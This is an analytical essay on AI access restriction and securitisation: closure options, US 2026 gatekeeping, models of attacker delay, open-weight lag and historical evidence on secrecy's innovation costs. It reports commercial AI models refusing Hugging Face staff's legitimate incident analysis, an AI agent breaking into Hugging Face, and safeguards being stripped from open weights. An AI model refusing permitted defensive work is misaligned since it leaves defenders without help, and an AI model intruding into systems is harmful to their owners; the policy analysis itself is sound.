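# Closing and securitising AI research: the options, their costs and benefits, and the tools governments can use

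## What can be closed, to whom, and by whom

Closing AI research means restricting who may see, use or build on that research or the things it depends on. Closure is partial when some outsiders keep access and full when none do. Developers close parts of their work to protect their income, to keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders, or because a government tells them to, even though they would often prefer to sell what the government restricts.

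In the mid-2010s AI was a fairly open field. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code. The frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is now much less open. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released that month, none of which outsiders can download. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to cut foreigners off from two commercial models.

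### Seven things to close

A developer or a state can close off access to findings, code, data, model weights, running models, compute, or people and the facilities they work in. How much outsiders lose depends heavily on which of these is closed.

Findings, such as an algorithm, a training method or the result of a failed experiment, are the least tangible. Withholding a paper does not stop others from making the same discovery, and people take ideas with them when they change jobs. Publishing a paper also does not give readers the system it describes. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because the reader has to find the right training settings and may be using different hardware. She concluded that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code.

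Code includes the programs that train a model and the programs that run it. A competent outsider who lacks either can try to write a substitute. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model but withheld the code that produced text. Some users then couldn't get any text from it, while others found replacement code online and had a working chatbot. Shevlane concludes more generally that no level of partial disclosure of technical know-how lets people learn enough to do good with it but too little to do harm.

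Without the training data, an outsider can run and adapt a published model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Much of the dispute over the term "open source AI" is about whether developers must release that data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems whose developers release everything, including the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the data instead. But Solaiman (2023) says in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that nobody can replicate the same model without all of its original training data, even with every other component.

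Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights fit in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the developer cannot take them back. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere. When a developer keeps the weights, outsiders can use the model through whatever service the developer offers, wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, or try to steal the file. Bengio and colleagues estimated the wait at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of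 December 2025.

Shevlane calls that service structured access. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the user sends requests and gets answers. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the software, as when the model refuses a request, or through the procedure around it, as when the developer vets applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from building a version without those limits. Bengio and colleagues distinguish degrees of access, from use through a single application, to use through an API (a channel by which other people's software can send requests to the model), to permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a special purpose.

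Even under structured access, a rival can collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model on them, a technique known as distillation. Refusing someone access therefore also denies them this training data. According to one unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed a planned November release partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

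Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, is the only asset on the list that is mostly heavy equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make it easier to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they draw so much power, suppliers can physically exclude buyers, officials can count chips, and a handful of firms dominate several steps of production. Exclusion is much harder with data, algorithms and trained models. An outsider short of compute can still rent it abroad, use inferior chips or take longer. A US rule of 19 November 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, then looked for capacity in Europe, planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, and expected its usual six months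 between major releases to become twelve or more if it lost overseas computing entirely.

A state or a company can close off knowledge that people have never written down by using hiring restrictions, security clearances and locked buildings. Outsiders can then learn only from what the project publishes and from people who leave it. Even the open laboratories of 2017 were closed in this respect. Bostrom observed that a maximally open laboratory would put always-on webcams and microphones in its offices.

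### Openness about the project itself

The seven assets are what somebody would need to build or run a model. A laboratory can also keep information about itself secret, and Bostrom's classification of openness includes this. He distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and treats openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. He does not list weights or access to a running model separately.

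He splits the concept because the right policy may differ from one kind of openness to the next. Openness about safety techniques seems to him clearly good, provided that it does not give away too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals, which for him include values and governance, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. He has mixed views on openness about capabilities (what a system can do and what its makers expect next), which helps society prepare but also shows a government exactly when and where to step in and take over. He worries that sharing science and source code would tighten the race between developers. He allows that a project might start open and close later, but its early openness would then not be a credible promise to share the final product, since everyone could see that the project had kept the option of closing.

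A restriction on "AI research" that doesn't specify which kind will also cover safety techniques and statements of goals, the two kinds for which Bostrom finds the weakest case for secrecy.

### To whom, and by whom

Naming the asset settles one question out of three. The others are who loses access and who makes the decision.

The excluded group may be the public, foreigners, commercial rivals or everyone outside government, and these groups overlap in practice. When Anthropic offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of US organisations in September 2026, as tbreak reported, it excluded both the general public and all foreign customers. An order can also cut off more people than it names. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic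 switched the models off for everybody because it saw no clean way to comply otherwise, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for RUSI, the London defence and security institute.

The decision may lie with the developer, a state, or a group of states that adopt the same restriction. Most of the literature on release assumes that the developer decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this point about both Solaiman and Shevlane, and proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead. Shevlane did write that governments could regulate decisions about access. By the summer of 2026 the US government was moving in that direction, but had published little about how it would do so. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the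 matter who said that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

### A ladder of closure

The options can stand in rough order, from the least restriction to the most, with the state's role growing towards the top.

1. Open publication. The BigScience research collaboration released its language model BLOOM with weights, data and code, subject to some licence restrictions on use.
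2. Voluntary withholding. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in stages, and its policy director at the time spoke of the danger of disinformation.
3. Tiered access, in which different groups of users get different capabilities, safeguards or release dates. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported.
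4. State-gated access. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.
5. Classified work in private firms. The nearest public case is the US government's testing of companies' models against benchmarks that it keeps classified, which Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) discusses. That is classified work on private models, and falls short of a firm doing its own research under classification.
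6. A centralised project, in which one government-run or government-directed programme holds most or all frontier development. The usual example comes from another field: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under the US Army.

A government can gain a lot of power over AI research without owning anything, by adding controls one at a time. Writers on the subject call this soft nationalisation.

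Access to a capability can also widen quickly. In early November 2026 OpenAI let only vetted security teams use its most capable cybersecurity model, saying that general release was too risky. Two weeks later it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026). Anyone relying on restricted access to keep a capability scarce should therefore consider how long the restriction will last.

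A country can be on several rungs at once. The United States in late 2026 requires licences for some Chinese use of rented American chips, reviews leading closed models before release, and takes a hands-off approach to open ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the administration had left open models outside its framework for frontier AI, although some of the most advanced come from China. A single company can also be on several rungs. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models but offered GPT-5 only as a service.

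### Securitisation

Arguments for the upper rungs usually rest on national security. When such an argument takes hold, the result is what security scholars call securitisation, in which somebody recasts an issue as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and to move decisions from ordinary politics, with its debate, disclosure and oversight, to a narrow circle. The term does not imply that the threat is false. According to the Copenhagen School, the scholars who developed the concept, securitisation succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim.

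Hurel argues that the description fits frontier AI in 2026. She cites changes in language and institutions. Officials and companies speak of models as "capabilities", and the British and American testing bodies have shifted their emphasis from safety to security. Her stronger evidence concerns government decisions. An executive order in early June set up a voluntary arrangement under which the US government sees certain models before anyone else, and a classified threshold determines which ones. Lutnick's letter followed ten days later. She contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published articles of the AI Act. She objects that outsiders can't see the American criteria or challenge the result, not that the government has access. She expects this to fragment the rules, exclude allies, and leave each company to bargain with Washington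 alone.

Later events mostly support her. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal testing centre had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had recently become involved in its reporting lines.

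Securitisation is only a partial fit. The hands-off policy on open models is hard to reconcile with a belief in an existential threat, at least one that Chinese open models might pose. The audience has also only partly accepted the restrictions. OpenAI went along with those in June but said in the same statement that government control over access should not become the long-term default. Hurel treats company gatekeeping as a practice that goes back to GPT-2, so not all restrictions in 2026 come from security officials. Securitisation describes how the US government decides who may use the leading closed models, but much less of what happens to the other assets on the list.

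### The main US developers in late 2026

Anthropic uses tiered access. Its Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin reports that most customers must pass a verification programme to get it. OpenAI has also used tiers but sells GPT-6.2 to the general public, and Google sells its Gemini 4 models through an API. Neither company lets customers download the weights of these models. OpenAI and Anthropic also have stronger systems that they have not released, according to an Axios investigation relayed by HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). The US government's arrangements with AI companies remain mostly voluntary in formal terms. On 3 December it met six signatories of its AI accord, including these three companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord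 on Thursday* (2026) reported that they agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month.

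## Working out whom closure would delay

Closure mostly buys time. Someone who wanted to use a withheld model for an attack has to get the same capability another way, and meanwhile other people are safer or have time to prepare. To estimate that benefit, an official has to name the actor, list its other routes to the capability, estimate how long they would take, and ask what defenders would do in the meantime. The actor comes first because the delay varies so much from one actor to another. A foreign intelligence service may be able to do its own research, steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary. A fraudster working alone may have to wait for a good enough open-weight model.

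OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is an early example. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the model's announcement and the release of its largest weights. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that within that time two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Anyone with the students' skills and computing budget therefore faced a delay of less than 264 days.

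### When a finding helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy is a poor defence and that people can only guard against attacks they understand. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the analogy with computer security holds. They considered only whether publishing a finding increases or reduces deliberate misuse, not the economic and scientific benefits of publishing.

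A finding helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have had it anyway. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new insight matters most to strong researchers who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps the less skilled, and weights help people who can't afford the training run. A developer that publishes the paper but withholds the weights therefore delays the people who can't afford training, but doesn't delay the strong researchers.

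How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard that fix is to distribute.

The case for publishing software flaws is strong on these tests. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. The case can be much weaker for biological hazards. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so instructions for making one help attackers far more than defenders. The case improves where scientists could develop a treatment in reasonable time. Publishing nuclear engineering favours attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better defences.

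Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is relatively hard to defend against, because it exploits social habits. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. No vendor can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose many AI researchers would have made the discovery without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does, though they don't estimate the fraction.

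Their favourable view of software disclosure now needs a qualification. According to a report of 29 October 2026, summarised in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, an open-weight model turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. The model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.AI, did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published patch also reveals the flaw it repairs. If an attacker can work backwards from the patch before users have installed it, software loses part of the advantage that Shevlane and Dafoe attributed to it.

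### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing tools. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues (2024) with the argument that an open model's risk has to be measured against its substitutes. It is hard to object to subtracting existing risk, but people disagree about what to count as existing risk.

One disagreement is over whether to count work that other developers are about to publish. Commey counts it, so if a competitor will release a similar model next month, withholding achieves at most a month's delay. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave it out. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because otherwise ten laboratories could each publish on the grounds that the other nine will. They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, and many small additions can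 indeed add up to a large one.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer acting alone can't stop its competitors from releasing models, so it should include their releases in its baseline. Anyone assessing a rule for a whole industry should leave out the releases that the rule would prevent. The US government is in between, because it can restrict American developers but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights. Its baseline should include Chinese open models, but it should include future American ones only if the government intends to allow them.

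It is also unclear what counts as an adequate substitute. Commey points out that a model may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out an intrusion unaided. Adequacy also depends on hardware. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who can download it can't use it. A substitute that is adequate for a state may also be useless to a criminal. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by the most capable wrongdoers, who are the hardest to hold back, because many others have less talent and computing power.

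### A model of who waits

Commey turns these considerations into a calculation. A laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can offer controlled access only, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with almost none. Sophisticated adversaries can look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, and their number grows as access gets easier. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many short of resources.

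Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random wait, with a constant rate of success. If an actor's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The rates of independent routes add, so an actor with two routes, each at a rate of 1 per year, has a combined rate of 2 and waits half a year on average. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth *q* to the actor, publishing immediately instead of withholding raises its expected capability after *t* years by *q* × e^(−λt).

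Commey's main result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more time with a capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. When they do, and the capability is equally useful to both groups, publication benefits the defenders more. Commey does not conclude that the laboratory should publish, because opportunistic attackers with almost no route to a substitute would gain nearly the full capability from a release, and nobody can recall published weights.

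To rank the four policies, Commey adds up the general benefits of access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, the nuisance that safeguards cause legitimate users, and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Under the starting inputs, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. With these inputs, the head start for defenders ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then nearly unrestricted publication. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading that as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

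The ranking is fragile. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publication with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. Controlled access ranked first in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when misuse was in the highest quarter. The speed of adversaries mattered less. Controlled access's share fell from 25.3% where they were slowest to 12.9% where they were fastest. The assumed benefits of openness mattered more than adversaries' speed, and raising them cut that share from 31.5% to 6.5%.

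The result also depends on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of the combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. As Commey acknowledges, the percentages are therefore not probabilities that a policy is right. The paper is a single-author preprint with assumed inputs, and it leaves out events that help everyone at once, such as an open release that adversaries and defenders download on the same day. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the two groups' waiting times. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers an advocate of closure should provide.

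### How far open models trail

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. It is the best-measured of the relevant numbers.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. They compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Under a stricter test, in which the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse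 on private benchmarks and because the leading laboratories don't release everything they have.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months in its tests of models released from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. One of these attacks was a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack active defenders. It also thinks its set-up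 slightly understated the open models' abilities.

Newer figures are similar. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months on cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its cyber index. A study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, found a lag of about 5.7 months. Because each group uses its own tests, the October figure isn't evidence that the lag has grown since July.

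A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as those the leading models could. This fits the findings of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The two bodies reached a similar conclusion in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

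The lag can change. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. A lag measured just before such a jump is a poor guide to how long others will need to match the new model.

### A worked illustration

If a developer withholds the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, a well-funded rival could build its own model, steal or distil the original, or adapt an open-weight substitute. A small group with no research staff could only wait for an open-weight model it can run on its own hardware.

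The waits below are illustrative assumptions. Six months for the open-weight substitute is within the range of the measured lags. Twelve months for the small group is the upper end of Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. The waits for building, theft and distillation are guesses. The last three rows follow from Commey's formulas.

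| | Well-funded rival | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait: own development | 12 months | no route |
| Average wait: theft or distillation | 24 months | no route |
| Average wait: open-weight substitute | 6 months | 12 months |
| Average wait, all routes together | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| Chance of no substitute after 6 months | 17% | 61% |
| Chance of no substitute after 12 months | 3% | 37% |

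The rival's three routes have rates of 1, 0.5 and 2 per year, which add up to 3.5, so its average wait is 12 ÷ 3.5 = 3.4 months. Withholding delays the small group three and a half times as long. That delay is most of the benefit of withholding if the group is a ransomware gang, but a drawback if it is a hospital's security team.

The rival may still matter more if it can do more damage. If it would do five times as much harm with the model as the gang would, then at six months publication would add more expected harm through the rival (5 × 0.17 = 0.87, from unrounded figures) than through the gang (0.61). By twelve months it would add less through the rival (0.15) than through the gang (0.37). The two are equal a little before the eighth month, so a reviewer who doesn't fix a date can argue that either one matters more.

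Better security would add little to the rival's delay. If the developer made theft and distillation impossible, the rival's average wait would rise only from 3.4 to 4 months. Without any open-weight substitute, it would rise to 8 months. The delay therefore depends mainly on whether other developers publish, though this would not hold for a rival that was better at stealing and worse at research.

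Finally, suppose that the developer gives selected defenders the model six months before publishing it, and that they take an average of 4.8 months to deploy protection, Commey's illustrative figure. The chance that a defender finishes before publication and before the rival finds a substitute is then 40%. A longer head start would barely help, since the chance would be only 42% even if the developer never published the model. Halving the average deployment time while keeping the six-month head start would raise the chance from 40% to 58%.

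The weakest assumption is the constant rate. It allows an open-weight substitute to appear in the first week, even though developers need time to catch up. If the substitute always arrived at exactly six months, the rival's average wait would be 4.2 months instead of 3.4.

### How long closure can work

If other developers keep publishing weights at the current pace, closing one model keeps its capabilities scarce for roughly half a year. People without the hardware to run a large open model will wait longer. But the developer may end the closure early, as OpenAI did in November with its restricted cyber capabilities.

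The lag is an imperfect guide to how long a stricter closure would delay competitors. It has mostly been observed for models that customers could use through a service, which let competitors train on the models' answers. If nobody outside the developer could use a model, competitors would lose that shortcut and might need longer to catch up, but nobody has measured how much longer.

How long closure helps also depends on whether a government fears a particular capability or a rival's relative position. If a capability helps criminals attack hospitals, closure only postpones the problem, because criminals who get it later can still use it even if better models exist by then. Closure can help for longer if the government wants to stay ahead of a rival. As long as its developers keep improving their models and keep the weights to themselves, the rival may match each model in turn and still be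 months behind the newest one.

The measured lags suggest that powerful offensive capabilities can be limited to benign actors for some months at a time, so the more sweeping conclusions about closure go too far. Uren (2026), for example, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer think such limits are possible.

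Those months help only if defenders use them. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, and there is some evidence that defenders are doing so. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix. Gold Eagle, a clearing house for passing AI-assisted findings to defenders, had begun sorting reports by the time the White House announced it in July, but Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly the flaws were fixed.

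Closure can also delay defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. These refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Closure has a similar limit, because a head start of a few months will not protect hospitals that need longer than that to install their defences.

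## Estimating the cost to innovation

A closure that keeps a capability from an attacker for six months also keeps it from many researchers during that time. The loss to innovation depends on what those researchers would have done with it. Economists have measured such losses in other fields where a government, a company or a war suddenly cut researchers off from each other's work.

### How closure slows research

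Researchers who can't see a result may spend money finding it again. Bostrom lists reduced duplication of effort as one benefit of giving up trade secrecy. In AI, the duplicated work may include an entire training run. Failed experiments are also worth sharing, because otherwise each laboratory pays to repeat them.

Closing research also means that fewer people build on each result. A method that its inventors use for chatbots may be useful in chemistry, but only if a chemist hears of it. Errors last longer, because only the organisation that produced a secret result, and people it permits, can try to reproduce it.

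Finally, closure gives companies and researchers less reason to do the work. A company earns less from an invention it isn't allowed to sell, and researchers can't build a reputation on papers that nobody is allowed to read. Bostrom thinks the desire to show one's skill is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from doing so.

The natural experiments below mostly concern lost follow-on work and lost incentives. They provide no estimate of how much longer errors last.

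### When secrecy pays for research

Secrecy may also speed up research, an economic argument that Bostrom traces to Joseph Schumpeter. Ideas are easy to copy, so a company earns little from its ideas if it can't stop others from copying them. A temporary monopoly limits the use of existing inventions but gives companies a reason to fund new ones. Requiring AI developers to publish could therefore slow progress.

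Bostrom expects that some incentives to innovate would remain without secrecy. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing. A company may also profit from something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells technical support for it. Companies do open research partly to keep up with their field, because doing original work builds the skill needed to use other people's. They also let their staff publish because many good researchers prefer employers who do.

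He reaches no general conclusion about rules that push developers towards openness. He is more confident that a single laboratory speeds progress when it chooses to be more open about basic research, because this does little to weaken other companies' incentives. He qualifies this by citing a growth model by Saint-Paul in which free ideas can displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

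This argument supports letting companies keep secrets and sell the products they make with them, but not a government order that also forbids the sales, because the company then pays for the research and gets no monopoly profit. An order that bars only sales to foreign customers is less damaging, since the company can still sell at home.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

The United States has tried compulsory closure on a large scale. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret, which suspended the patent and usually kept the invention off the market. It issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications, in fields from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses archives to trace 8,475 of the applications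 placed under secrecy orders. It leaves out the atomic bomb project because that project's patents stayed secret for much longer.

Gross first compared each firm's patenting in a field before and after the war with the share of its wartime applications there that the government had made secret. His estimates imply that a firm whose applications in a field were all made secret became 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret. The gap was still 25 points in 1956–60. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop in 1946–50 was 67 points. For larger firms it was 22 points, which was not statistically significant. Firms with contracts in the government's wartime research programme showed no significant drop either.

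Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks that many did cut back or redirect their research, because if they had only switched to trade secrets, the effect should have been stronger in large firms than in small ones.

Gross then looked at whether other inventors built on the secret work. Because the secrecy orders ended together, an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, using later citations as a sign of closely related invention. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation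 of follow-on inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words from wartime patents. About 10% of the words from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none of the words from secret patents did. Secrecy orders could also threaten firms' patent rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing its rights to an invention in Britain because the American secrecy order prevented it from pursuing its patent application there.

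The policy achieved its immediate purpose. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This is good evidence that the public did not learn of the inventions before then, but it can't show whether foreign spies did. Gross also could not estimate the effect on American invention as a whole, because the most heavily restricted fields grew quickly both before and after the war and he had no good comparison group.

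### Science divided after 1914

The First World War cut researchers off from foreign work. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the effects using lists of the world's university scientists and the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

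The share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp, relative to work from home, fell by about 85%. Scientists continued to cite enemy papers from before the war, so most of them probably did not know of the newer ones, rather than reading them and refusing to cite them out of hostility.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from their own country. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied more on American work. Their estimates imply that the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later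 appeared in patents. The results held when the economists excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they accounted for differences in countries' war losses.

Losing the best work did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers suffered at least twice the loss of those who had relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, scientists of above-average productivity lost five to fifteen times as much output as the rest. Closing only the most advanced AI research could therefore still do substantial harm to innovation, even if it affects few papers.

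### Genes and mice

Restrictions can slow research even when outsiders can still get access. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome but restricted the use of its data. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial work, large drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a resulting product needed a licence. AI companies offer their models through an API on similar terms. Celera's restriction on each gene ended when the publicly funded Human Genome Project resequenced it, by 2003 at the latest.

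Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared Celera's 1,682 genes with the rest of the 27,882 known genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, against 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap existed because the public project had sequenced genes with known medical importance first. After allowing for this in several ways, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced follow-on research and products by 20 to 30%.

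Her cleanest test used only Celera genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, with no sign that it had picked the more promising ones first. Annual publication rates for the two groups soon became similar, but less was still known about how the later group affected human traits. The data are consistent with a year of restriction causing a permanent loss of a year's research.

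Celera may still have been good for genetics overall. After it entered, the public project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. Williams did not try to weigh that gain against the later losses. She suggests that, once Celera had entered, paying it a lump sum to release its data might have served the public better. A government that wants AI research published could consider a similar payment.

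By contrast, agreements between the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and DuPont in the late 1990s loosened restrictions on academics' access to certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research before and after the agreements, using other mice as a control. The agreements brought in new researchers and led to more varied work. One measure of variety, according to the American Economic Association, was how often papers citing research on a mouse contained keywords that no earlier citing paper had used. Williams reports that a 2008 draft of the study found a 20 to 40% rise in citations.

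Murray and colleagues also found that researchers did not create fewer new mice after the change, which is some evidence against the fear that openness reduces investment. But a mouse costs far less to develop than a frontier model, so the finding is only weak evidence of whether AI companies would keep investing.

### Applying the estimates to AI

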